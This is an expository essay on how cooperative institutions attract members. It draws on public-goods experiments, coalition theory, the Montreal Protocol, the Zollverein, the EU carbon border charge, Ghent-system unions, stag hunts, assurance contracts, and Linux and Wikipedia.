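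The freedom to choose mattered as well as the sanctions. In *Voting with Feet*, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009) ran the experiment with punishment but no rewards and got a similar result. When they then assigned people to the two institutions, making each grow just as it had when people chose, contributions were significantly lower. Holding the groups at a fixed size instead made no significant difference, so slow growth did not explain the success. It seems to have depended on who joined first. People who intend to contribute have little to fear from punishment, so they tend to be the founders.

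In another of Gürerk's experiments, players who received a history of earlier results were less reluctant to join the punishing group, punished less, and reached full cooperation sooner.

Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the 2006 experiment between 2019 and 2021 with 1,008 people, 144 in each of seven European laboratories. They decided in advance what would count as a successful replication. At least 75% of participants had to choose sanctions in the final round, with a majority choosing them in significantly more than half of the groups, and both contributions and earnings had to be significantly higher with sanctions than without. The table shows behaviour in the final round, in tokens.

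| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
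| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Every laboratory except Oxford and Warsaw met all the conditions. Too few people chose sanctions in Oxford, and the advantage in earnings was not statistically significant in either place. Valencia met them even though people in its sanctioning institution contributed barely half their tokens. Unlike in 2006, most people chose sanctions in the first round, between 53% and 69% depending on the laboratory. But they earned less than the others in that round in every laboratory, so early losses seem to be a regular feature of the institution.

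### What punishment costs, and whom it hits

People who have earned less under a system with punishment may vote against it. Botelho, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Endogenous choice of institutional punishment mechanisms to promote social cooperation*, had 180 students in Florida play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in pairs that changed every round. The students then voted on the rules for one last round, played for ten times the money. A majority voted for punishment in only one of 13 sessions, and in another all 26 students voted against it. Punishment had raised contributions from 5.5 to 7.4 tokens out of 20, but it had usually cost more than it gained. Students who had earned more without punishment were 64 percentage points more likely to vote against it.

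This result is compatible with the 2006 experiment, in which members of the sanctioning institution also earned less at first, averaging 36.7 tokens before the fifth round compared with 42.6 in the other institution. A majority vote at that point might well have abolished sanctions. Because people chose individually, the minority who wanted sanctions could go ahead without persuading anyone else. The Florida students could not do this because they could not choose their partners and the majority's choice bound everyone. On this evidence, voluntary participation can help a cooperative system get through an early period of lower earnings that a majority would not accept.

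Some people also pay to punish those who contributed at least as much as they did. Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found this in all 16 cities where they ran the same experiment, with 1,120 undergraduates in total. Students played in fixed groups of four, for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Such punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens students punished these contributors about as harshly as free riders.

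Punishment accordingly raised contributions much more in some cities than in others. In Boston average contributions were 18 of 20 tokens with punishment and 9.3 without, and in Melbourne they were 14.1 and 4.9. In Athens they were 5.7 with punishment and 6.4 without, and in Riyadh 6.9 and 7.6. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Cities whose students punished contributors more had lower average contributions.

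Revenge is a likely motive, since students who had just been punished were more likely to punish contributors in the next round. Students also punished contributors more in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in countries where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A cooperative that relies on its members to discipline one another may therefore work best where courts and police already work well, which would make it less useful as a substitute for them.

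People could not leave their group in that experiment, and being able to leave might limit the damage. In Istanbul, one of the cities where punishment achieved little, contributions averaged 7.1 tokens. But Lo Iacono and colleagues mention a later study in Turkey, by Gürdal, Gürerk and Yahşi, in which people could choose their institution and the main findings of 2006 held. The parameters differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

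### Shared norms, judges and votes

Groups can avoid much of the early cost if members first find out what the others expect. Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, offered people a choice of four institutions in each of 20 rounds. The first had no punishment, and the second let members punish one another as in the earlier experiments. The third also let members punish one another, but first each member privately stated how much everyone should contribute and then saw the group's average answer. The fourth asked the same question, but only one elected member could punish, and the whole group shared the cost.

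Hardly anyone chose the group that had punishment but no question about norms. After a few rounds, about 45% of people were in the group with the question and mutual punishment, and about 55% were in the group with an elected punisher. Both groups contributed at very high levels from the start and needed little punishment. Members of the group with an elected punisher were substantially better off than people without punishment from the first round, and elected punishers almost never punished high contributors. When Fehr and Williams removed the question, mutual punishment became less efficient and its long-run share dropped to about 30%. Other research has found that the question has no effect on cooperation when nobody can punish, so it probably works by letting people know what the punishers will enforce.

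Punishment still has to be funded, and members can free ride on the punishment fund too. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* tested which kind of free rider a fund should punish first. When the fund first punished people who had not contributed to the public good, too few people supported it and it ran short. When it first punished people who had not paid into the fund, nearly everyone paid and enough was left to punish the other free riders. The order made no difference when punishment resources were plentiful.

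Such a fund can be stable and still leave players with low earnings. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment*, punishing people who did not support the fund made cooperation steadier, but players earned only about €0.51 a round on average, compared with the €1.05 they would have earned from full cooperation without punishment. They would have earned more by punishing one another directly instead of using the fund.

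Voting has a similar difficulty, which matters because members are supposed to govern cooperatives. In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (Salahshour, Shabani and colleagues, 2026), 58 groups of five voted on how to share a doubled pool, while 18 other groups shared it equally without a vote. Members could vote to give the pool to those who contributed at least the average, those who contributed no more than the average, or everyone equally. Without voting, people contributed an average of 3.88 of their 10 units over 25 rounds. When voting was free, they contributed 6.99, mostly because voters rewarded contributors.

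When each vote cost 3 units, contributions averaged 5.12 and members abstained 40% of the time, compared with 2% when voting was free. Those who still voted did not turn against contributors. Within a group, people who abstained did better than those who paid to vote, and others learned to abstain too.

Higher earnings do not explain all movement between groups. In *When to Leave the Carrots for the Sticks*, Chugunova, Luhan and Nicklisch (2017) had people choose between a group that could punish and a group that could reward. Two players who spent all their spare tokens on rewarding each other could receive 60 tokens each, almost twice the 32 they could get by contributing everything. Nearly everyone started in the reward group, and about 90% were there halfway through the 30 rounds. People then began moving to the punishment group, although average earnings there were no higher.

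Full contributors left first, typically after the others had stopped rewarding them. In their new group they contributed almost everything, with hardly any punishment. Chugunova and colleagues think unequal incomes drove the full contributors out. If so, a cooperative may attract people from a richer rival by treating contributors fairly, though contributors who can earn much more elsewhere may see fairness differently.

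Letting people move between groups can also spread better rules by giving them a reason to adopt those rules at home instead of leaving. Cobo-Reyes, Katz and Meraglia, in *Endogenous Sanctioning Institutions and Migration Patterns*, gave people a home group where a given contribution brought them a higher return than it would elsewhere. One group fined people 80% of whatever they held back and charged each member 15 tokens out of 50 to fund this, and the other had no sanctions. When the rules were fixed, people spent less than 73% of the time in their home groups, as many moved to the group with fines. When members could vote on their group's rules every five rounds, the figure rose to 83%, and by the end 62% of people voted for sanctions. Contributions were about the same in both versions, but the group that lost members under fixed rules kept more of them when it could vote, and earned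 more.

### What small stakes and free movement leave out

In most of these experiments people change institutions by pressing a key. They can see what everyone in the other group earned, and can switch back in the next round. Experiments that charge for moving suggest that a modest fee does not stop people. Students in Ehrhart and Keser's experiment had to pay half a round's income for each move and still moved about 41 times per population, but moves outside the laboratory usually cost far more.

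The experimenters also set up the institution in advance, so participants don't have to draft rules, borrow money or persuade the first dozen people to join. A computer collects every fine. In the 2006 design, as in the evolutionary models, a few founders can be as productive per head as the whole population.

The founders' losses also lasted only about four rounds, or a few minutes. The founders of a real cooperative could face bad years and would need savings to get through them.

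Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. Florida students earned about $39 for up to two hours, and the Hamburg students in Chugunova's experiment about €25. With more at stake, free riding would be more tempting, but members would also have more reason to enforce the rules. Fines would hurt more, and the people who paid them could take revenge outside the game. In the laboratory, anonymity prevents such revenge, and in most of these experiments players also can't recognise one another from one round to the next.

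The biggest difference is that no one owns the rival group in the 2006 experiment or can stop people leaving it. That group has no sanctions and is unproductive. Its free riders take advantage of its contributors for a while, but when the contributors leave, the free riders can follow them and share in the gains. The experiments therefore give good evidence that cooperative institutions can draw people out of disorganised ones, but hardly any about whether they can draw people away from an employer or a state that profits from keeping them.

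## When outsiders enjoy the benefits without joining

In the experiments on choosing a group, people who stayed out of the group with sanctions got nothing from it, but many real agreements help people who never signed them. When a few countries cut their emissions, every country gets a slightly cooler climate. Employers often pay non-members the union wage too, and a grower outside a farm marketing pool sells at the price the pool supports. Such an agreement can be good for everyone and still have trouble attracting members, because each new member makes staying outside more comfortable.

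### Why people skip a good agreement

Economists have designed rules under which self-interested people pay for an efficient amount of a public good, in shares that reflect how much each person values it. Saijo and Yamato (1999), in *A voluntary participation game with a non-excludable public good*, pointed out that these rules assume everyone takes part. They added an earlier stage in which each person decides whether to join, and outsiders still enjoy the good. In many situations, someone then does better by staying out when all the others join.

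*Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato, 2008) illustrates this with two people who have 10 and 20 units of money. Each unit they pay buys one unit of the public good. If both join, the first pays 5 and the second pays 6, and both enjoy 11 units of the good. If the first stays out, the second still pays 6. The first person's satisfaction is her remaining money multiplied by the amount of the good, so she gets 5 × 11 = 55 by joining and 10 × 6 = 60 by staying out. The second person also does better by staying out if the first joins, though by a smaller margin.

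If the first person expected the second to stay out, she would join, because otherwise there would be no public good. Economists often check only whether people prefer joining to having no agreement, and these rules pass that test. The test assumes that a single refusal ends the agreement for everyone. Saijo and Yamato found that in larger groups, a person joins only if she expects a larger share of the others to stay out, which fits Olson's view that large groups provide less of a public good.

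### Ten countries around a sea

Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea, and each either cleans up its rivers or doesn't. Cleaning up costs a country 3.5 and is worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. No country will clean up alone, since it would pay 3.5 to gain 1. If some of them sign a treaty, the signatories all clean up as long as that leaves them better off than if none of them did.

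| Signatories | Each signatory nets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (acting would lose them 0.5 each) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

A stable coalition is a group that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. A coalition of five countries is not stable, because a country that leaves raises its payoff from 1.5 to 4. A coalition of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would lose by continuing to cooperate, so they would stop, and the leaver's payoff would fall from 0.5 to zero. An outsider who joined the four would see its payoff fall from 4 to 1.5. Every coalition larger than four breaks up for the same reason as the coalition of five, so the countries end up with a total payoff of 26 out of a possible 65.

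The remaining members of a larger coalition could threaten to stop cleaning if anyone left. If all ten had signed, a member who believed the threat would expect 0 from leaving and 6.5 from staying, and would stay. But the other nine would each lose 5.5 by carrying it out, so nobody would believe them. The threat works in the coalition of four only because the remaining three would want to stop.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines this difficulty in treaties between states, which no third party can enforce. In one model, countries choose once whether to sign. In the other, they deal with each other indefinitely and can punish cheats, but only with punishments they would not agree to call off. In both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties achieve little more than the countries would by acting separately. Likewise, if the ten-country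 example had a hundred countries with the same costs and benefits, the stable coalition would still have four members, and it would achieve 4% of the possible gain.

A long list of signatories is not necessarily a good sign either. If cleaning up cost 8.5 instead of 3.5, nine of the ten countries would sign, because it would take nine to make acting worthwhile. But even if all ten signed, each would gain only 1.5. In this example, membership is broad when there is little to gain from it.

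### Bargaining among those who turn up

The ten countries would also have to settle which four of them sign, since each would rather be one of the other six. Bargaining may not solve this problem. The Coase theorem holds that people who can enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, but Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argued that if bargaining is truly voluntary, people may also choose not to take part. In their model, each person first decides separately whether to participate, and only those who do then bargain.

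Dixit and Olson found outcomes ranging from fully efficient to extremely inefficient. Suppose ten countries need one lighthouse, which costs 3.5 and is worth 1 to each of them. If exactly four come to a meeting about it, they build it and split the cost, and none regrets coming, because the lighthouse would not be built if any one of them had stayed away. But nothing determines which four come. If all ten choose independently and with the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to come about 10% of the time, and they build the lighthouse only about 1% of the time. Dixit and Olson also found that very small transaction costs are enough to upset the efficient outcome.

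*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment with Dixit and Olson's game in which groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicted. In Akira Okada's model of negotiation, people reopen any contract that leaves someone out, and everyone ends up in a single agreement unless the talks break off first. The six outsiders around the sea could then demand favourable terms for signing. Full membership adds 39 to the total, enough to give each of the ten countries 3.9 more than it had with four signatories. The outsiders would end up with 7.9 each and the original four with 4.4, so countries would still have a reason to hold back at the start.

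Being able to exclude outsiders doesn't always get them to join. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, showed that people may stay out while others pay for a club good, such as a swimming pool, and then negotiate for access. Suppose a pool costs 12 and is worth 10 to each of two neighbours. If they build it together, each gains 4. If one builds it alone, she might let the other in for a fee of 5, half of what swimming is worth to him, so that he gains 5 and she gains 3. Each would therefore rather wait for the other to build. She could remove his reason to wait by refusing him access permanently, but once the pool exists, refusing would lose her the fee.

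### Charging people for staying out

A country that leaves a coalition of five or more saves 3.5 but loses the benefit of 1 it got from its own clean-up, so it gains 2.5. If the members can make every outsider lose more than 2.5, for example by taxing its exports, no country gains by leaving. With a penalty of 3, a country that left the full coalition would get 6 instead of 6.5. With the same penalty and a coalition of four, an outsider would get 1 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it would join, and the others would follow until all ten had signed.

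Dixit and Olson likewise described a kind of coercion that would restore efficiency. But a penalty means joining is not fully voluntary, even when everyone ends up better off.

Whether the penalty is fair depends partly on its size. The country that left the full coalition and paid a penalty of 3 would still have 6, compared with nothing if there were no treaty. The members would be taking back part of a benefit they had paid for. A penalty of 12 could not count as a contribution to shared costs, because it would leave the country 3 worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

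Countries also differ in what joining costs them. Suppose one of the ten would have to pay 9 to clean its rivers. It would get 1 by joining and 9 by staying out, so the others would need a penalty above 8 to bring it in. It would then have 1 while the others had 6.5 each. If each of the other nine gave it 0.5, it would have 5.5, the others would have 6 each, and a penalty just above 3.5 would be enough. Paying poorer members is fairer and also lets the coalition use smaller penalties.

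Penalties work just as well for bad agreements. A cartel can punish a firm that sells too cheaply, and the Wolverhampton employers who sold locks at a loss were in effect penalising workers who had left to work for themselves. So if a coalition grows by penalising outsiders, that is no evidence that it is a cooperative system. A better sign is that outsiders can avoid the penalty by doing what the members do, without joining.

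### The Montreal Protocol

Protecting the ozone layer and protecting the climate both partly resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the work to others, and Barrett (1999) classed them together for that reason. Governments have nevertheless made much more progress on ozone. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere and were then common in refrigerators and spray cans.

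Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year. Later they also stopped selling CFCs to non-members and buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member was exempt from these bans if the members found that it was meeting the same limits. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1991 richer members paid into a fund that covered much of the cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By September 2009 every UN member state had joined.

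It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans achieved. South Korea, which exported cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992 and is a common example of a country that joined because of them. But the fund gave poorer countries another reason to join, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. The US government had also estimated that cutting CFCs would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country did the same. In the ten-country example, this corresponds to a cost below 1, so the United States needed no treaty to act. Members rarely had to use the bans against a large economy, which could mean the threat worked or that most countries would have joined without it.

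The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases had no such trade bans. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. This comparison suggests that trade measures help, but cutting carbon dioxide also costs much more than replacing CFCs. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argued that tightening Kyoto's generous limits would not help unless a new treaty could also enforce participation and compliance. He thought trade restrictions might do this, but that strong ones could lack credibility and legitimacy. Members also lose trade when they shut out a large partner, so they may not carry out the threat. He recommended separate but linked agreements on individual gases, among other things, instead of one treaty for everything.

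### The Zollverein

Outsiders sometimes lose when others cooperate, even if no one sets out to penalise them. The Zollverein, the customs union of German states, is an example. In 1818 Prussia replaced its internal tolls with a single tariff at its borders and charged duties on goods passing through. Several small states lay wholly or partly inside Prussian territory, so their merchants could hardly trade without paying. One of them, Schwarzburg-Sondershausen, brought its enclosed territory into the Prussian system in 1819 in return for a share of the revenue.

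Hesse-Darmstadt joined Prussia's customs union in 1828. In the same year Saxony, Hanover, Hesse-Kassel and others formed a rival association to resist Prussia, but Hesse-Kassel changed sides in 1831. The Zollverein took effect on 1 January 1834 with 18 states and about 23 million people. Frankfurt had signed a trade treaty with Britain in 1832 to avoid joining. As its neighbours joined, its merchants faced tariffs on more and more sides, and the city left the British treaty and joined in 1836.

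In the ten-country example, an outsider gains 1 whenever someone else joins. But each accession to the Zollverein closed off another market to the states outside, so staying out became more and more expensive. The economic historian Florian Ploeckl has argued that Prussia negotiated with states a few at a time, instead of calling a general conference, because each accession weakened the position of the states still outside.

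The terms were also attractive. Members shared customs revenue by population, which suited small and poor states, and until 1867 any member could veto changes. The appeal of these terms is difficult to separate from the pressure of being surrounded, which would have been much the same if Prussia had offered worse terms.

### Climate clubs and the EU's border charge

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed applying this kind of pressure to climate policy. Members of the club would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from nonmembers. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions of the world, with carbon prices between $12.50 and $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. Small tariffs produced a large, stable coalition with substantial cuts, although higher carbon prices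 made members harder to keep.

*Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023) explains that Nordhaus discussed two kinds of penalty, a tariff on all imports from outsiders and a duty on the carbon emitted in making the imported goods. The European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism resembles the second. It charges importers of steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen for the emissions involved in producing them. According to Neder's *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026), the charge has applied in full since January 2026, although lawmakers are still changing the rules.

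In 2025 EU lawmakers exempted about 90% of importers from the EU's carbon border charge because they import so little, but the charge still covers 99% of emissions, according to the European Parliament's *CBAM*. On 1 December 2026 the Council of the EU and the Parliament provisionally agreed on stronger rules, according to the Council's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). From January 2028, the charge would extend to 417 products made with significant amounts of steel or aluminium. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the deal, The News International reports in *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026). The deal also includes an emergency brake for when prices spike, according to Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026).

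The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon themselves. If an exporter owes the EU €80 on a tonne of steel and its own government starts charging €80, the exporter pays the same amount, but its own government keeps the money. In November 2026 the European Commission settled how importers can deduct carbon prices paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, lists Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the countries whose systems qualify. The deduction covers only what a producer paid after subtracting free permits and rebates. The foreign price must also apply to goods sold at home, so a government cannot keep the money by taxing only its exports to Europe.

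That condition makes the incentive weak for a large country that exports little of its output to the EU. Neder reports that only 0.8% of China's flat steel production is exported to the EU and subject to the charge. A domestic carbon price would also cover the other 99.2%. Neder expects Chinese exporters to owe about €1.4 billion a year by 2034 if their goods have average Chinese emissions. If they sent only their cleanest products to Europe, they would owe about €300 million, and higher European prices would leave them better off overall. China could do this without reducing its total emissions.

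Carbon pricing has spread. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon-pricing policies, seven more than a year earlier, covering just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Reuters (2026) lists India, Japan, Mauritania, Serbia and Vietnam among the countries with new schemes. The average price is only about $21 a tonne. The European Commission's *How EU climate diplomacy is driving carbon pricing around the world* gives the EU much of the credit, but some governments would have acted for their own reasons.

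In *Carbon pricing beyond borders*, Bahí, Fuchs and Reverdy (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the border charge, using data on 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries that sold more of the affected goods to the EU became more likely to announce carbon pricing after the Commission previewed the charge in 2019. Each extra percentage point of exposure to the charge raised the probability by about 2%. The effect was concentrated in high-income and upper-middle-income countries, perhaps because poorer ones lack the institutions to run such a system. The study measures announcements, so it cannot show how strict the new policies will be.

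Timothé Beaufils and colleagues simulated trade between 43 countries with an EU carbon price of $100 a tonne, according to *How the EU’s carbon price on imports strengthens climate policies globally* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). In the model, the EU's carbon price without a border charge cut global emissions by 305 million tonnes a year, because production moving abroad offset 40% of the European reduction. Adding the charge raised the global cut to 399 million tonnes. When other countries could respond, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted carbon prices, and the cut reached 691 million tonnes. China joined only if the price was below $20.

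Critics in developing countries, including India and South Africa, object that the EU imposed its own carbon price on them without their agreement. The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes the charge as a constraint on late industrialisers, but also as an opportunity for countries that can produce low-carbon goods cheaply. The EU can reply that its own producers face a carbon price too, and that exporters who pay one at home can deduct it. The charge is also narrower than Nordhaus's tariff, which would fall on every product from a country outside the club. But the Montreal Protocol combined its trade bans with a fund for poorer members and gave them more time to comply. If the border charge mainly leads richer countries to adopt a carbon price, poorer ones may pay the charge instead.

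### Unions that run unemployment insurance

Many agreements avoid penalties by giving members something that outsiders cannot get, which Olson called a selective incentive. In Finland, Sweden, Denmark and Belgium, unions have long run funds that pay unemployment benefits, with large state subsidies. This is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that began subsidising union funds around 1900. In Finland, many wage agreements cover whole industries, so workers benefit whether or not they belong to the union. Unemployment insurance gave them a reason to join anyway, since most people got it together with union membership.

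In the early 1990s an independent unemployment fund opened to Finnish workers in any occupation, without requiring union membership. Suppose a union charges €360 a year for membership and insurance, and the independent fund charges €100 for insurance alone. The extra €260 pays for wage bargaining, which benefits the worker whether or not she joins the union, and for help in disputes at work, which she may not expect to need.

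In a 2006 article, the economists Petri Böckerman and Roope Uusitalo reported that the share of Finnish employees in unions had fallen by more than ten percentage points in less than ten years. Changes in the workforce and in the kinds of jobs people held explained about a quarter of the fall. Böckerman and Uusitalo concluded that the independent fund was the main cause. Some of the fall may also reflect Finland's recovery from a severe depression, during which insurance had looked especially valuable.

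Sweden had a similar experience without a comparable newcomer. In 2007 its government sharply raised the fees that members paid to unemployment funds, and the unionised share of employees fell from 77% in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Many of those who left had apparently joined for the insurance, so the high membership of earlier years overstated how many people were willing to pay for collective bargaining. Still, most members in both Finland and Sweden stayed, even though they could have received the negotiated wage without paying dues.

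## When joining pays only if enough others join

A cooperative can fail even when nobody wants to free ride, because joining may not be worthwhile until enough others have joined. Suppose a town has 100 taxi drivers who earn $18 an hour at a conventional company. A cooperative could pay each member 30 cents an hour for every driver who belongs to it, because passengers order more rides when a car is always nearby. With all 100 drivers it would pay $30 an hour, and nobody would want to leave. With only 20 it would pay $6, so its members would earn more at the conventional company.

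The 61st member would be the first to earn more than $18. The cooperative's critical mass is therefore 60 drivers, the number who must already have joined before joining pays for the next person. If only 55 join, they will gradually return to the company, but if 65 join, the other 35 will follow.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates this problem from free riding by imagining a town that needs a dike. No resident would knowingly leave the work to the others, but none of them knows that the others feel the same way. A half-built dike holds back no water, so anyone who expects the others to stay home stays home too, and the town floods even though it has no free riders.

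### The stag hunt

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 essay on inequality. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The table shows what one hunter gets.

| | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 10 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 7 | 7 |

In the public goods game, withholding pays better whatever the others do. In the stag hunt, each hunter's best choice is to do what the other does, so if both hunt stag or both hunt hare, neither would do better by switching alone. Elster's assurance game among workers has the same structure.

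Hunting stag has a higher expected payoff than hunting hare only if the other hunter is more than 70% likely to hunt stag too. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so puts the chance at 50%, expects 5 from stag and 7 from hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used the term "risk-dominant" for the outcome that is best under this kind of uncertainty. Each hunter also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which makes hare even more attractive.

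The worse outcome also tends to last once a population has settled on it. Suppose 100 villagers hunt in random pairs, do whatever would have paid best last season, and occasionally try the other animal at random. If they all hunt hare, about 70 would have to switch in the same season before stag paid better, but if they all hunt stag, about 30 switching would make hare pay better. In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob showed that when these random switches are rare, a population like this spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant outcome, which here is everyone hunting hare.

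Coordination is harder in larger groups. In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and everyone's earnings depended on the lowest level in the group. In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest effort fell to 1 within a few rounds, while most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7.

An employer can deter people from joining a cooperative without matching its terms. If the hare is worth 8 instead of 7, a hunter must be more than 80% sure that the other will hunt stag, even though the stag is still worth 10. If the hare is worth only 4, the hunter needs to be just over 40% sure, and the stag becomes the risk-dominant choice. People with poor outside options should therefore find it easier to take a chance on a cooperative. In the evolutionary models with abstainers, by contrast, a decent outside option helped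 cooperation because it got rid of free riders.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people pledge

An assurance contract binds the people who sign it only if enough others sign too. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. The taxi drivers could each promise to move to the cooperative if at least 61 of them signed. A driver who signed could not end up in a cooperative of 20. She would also gain nothing by staying out while the others joined, because only members get the higher pay.

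The contract works less well for a dike, which protects everyone. The town's mayor can promise to start work only if enough people turn up, so that nobody risks wasting their effort, but Olson's objection to pledges still applies. In Tabarrok's example, those who help build a successful dike gain 900, while someone who stays at home while others build it gains 950.

The mayor could also announce that the dike will go up only if everyone signs. Nobody can then enjoy it without helping, but the plan can still fail if people expect others to refuse. A resident who expects two others to refuse knows that her signature will change nothing, so she won't sign if it takes even a short walk to the town hall. If signing takes no effort, 25 residents have more than 33 million combinations of signing and refusing in which nobody could do better by changing only their own choice, and the town gets its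 dike in only one of them.

### Paying people when the plan fails

Tabarrok's solution is to pay the signers if the plan fails. He calls this a dominant assurance contract because signing is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do. Suppose ten residents each value a service at 15. A founder offers to provide it for 10 each if all ten sign, and promises to pay each signer 1 if fewer do.

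| | The other nine all sign | Someone else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 5 | 1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

All ten sign, so the founder never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compares the promise to a guarantee on bank deposits, which costs nothing if it stops depositors from panicking. If the service costs 80 to provide, the founder makes 20. She could charge almost 15 and keep nearly the whole gain, but Tabarrok expects competing founders to push the price down towards 8.

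If only seven signatures are needed, exactly seven residents sign and the other three get the service without paying. Each of the seven would lose 5 by withdrawing, because the plan would fail without them. An eighth would pay 10 for a service he would get anyway. As with the ten countries around the sea, nothing determines who pays. If all ten decide independently and with the same probability, each signs about 57% of the time in equilibrium, and the plan succeeds only about 30% of the time. The founder can avoid this by requiring all ten signatures, but a single stubborn resident can then block the plan.

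If only signers can use the service, everyone signs, whatever the minimum number of signers. This helps many cooperatives. For example, a childcare cooperative with room for ten families could open with seven, and all ten would still want to join.

The contract works much less well when a benefit reaches everyone and the founder does not know what it is worth to each person. Tabarrok finds that if each person in a large group is equally likely to value the service at anything from 0 to 1, the founder does best to require about half of them to sign. The plan then succeeds only half the time, even if the service costs nothing to provide. It succeeds more often when people's values are closer together.

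In this case the founder's expected profit is what she would collect if exactly the required number signed, multiplied by the chance of that happening. With 100 people, she would collect 25 and the chance is about 8%, so she expects about 2 from a service worth 50 to the group. With 10,000 people, the chance is only 0.8%, and she expects about 20 from a service worth 5,000. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* (2023) shows that profit grows with the square root of the group's size, not in proportion to it as Tabarrok thought. It concludes that such contracts can rarely raise much money unless the founder can identify many people who value the good highly.

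The bonuses have worked in laboratory experiments. *Donation-based crowdfunding with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019) studied bonuses proportional to each person's pledge. These give anyone who expects a campaign to fall short a reason to pledge more, until pledges reach the target. *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) tested bonuses offered only to early contributors. Early pledges can bring in later ones because many people will give once they see others giving. Cason and colleagues report that bonuses designed to encourage early pledges nearly doubled the share of campaigns that succeeded, and that they paid for themselves even counting the bonuses on failed campaigns. Restricting the bonuses to early contributors worked as well as offering them to everyone, and cost less.

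These experiments tested whether people would give money to a project, and it is easier to get people to do that than to change employers. A driver who pledges to join a cooperative may find, when it is time to switch, that its app is bad or that her old company has raised her pay.

### Linux and Wikipedia

Some cooperative systems avoid the problem because they are useful to their first few members. In 1991 Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote the core of an operating system for his own computer and put the code online. A programmer who needed Linux to work with her printer could write the missing code and use it the same day, whether or not anyone else contributed. In Olson's terms, she was like the farmer who would dig the drainage channel alone. Copying the code cost almost nothing, so people who used it without contributing code did no harm, and some reported bugs. By November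 2017 all 500 of the world's fastest supercomputers ran Linux.

Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, opened in January 2001. An article on volcanoes is useful even if the encyclopedia has none on violins, so readers had a reason to come early, and some stayed to write. Its predecessor, Nupedia, required experts to approve each article and finished only about two dozen before it closed in 2003. Wikipedia had about 20,000 articles within a year and now has more than seven million in English alone. Microsoft discontinued its own encyclopedia, Encarta, in 2009.

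Linux and Wikipedia are exceptional, since most open-source projects never have more than a few contributors. But a small project can survive without a critical mass and wait years for more people to take an interest. Linux and Wikipedia show that a freely joined system can displace well-funded commercial rivals, but they are weak evidence about exploitative systems, because Encarta's users were free to leave.

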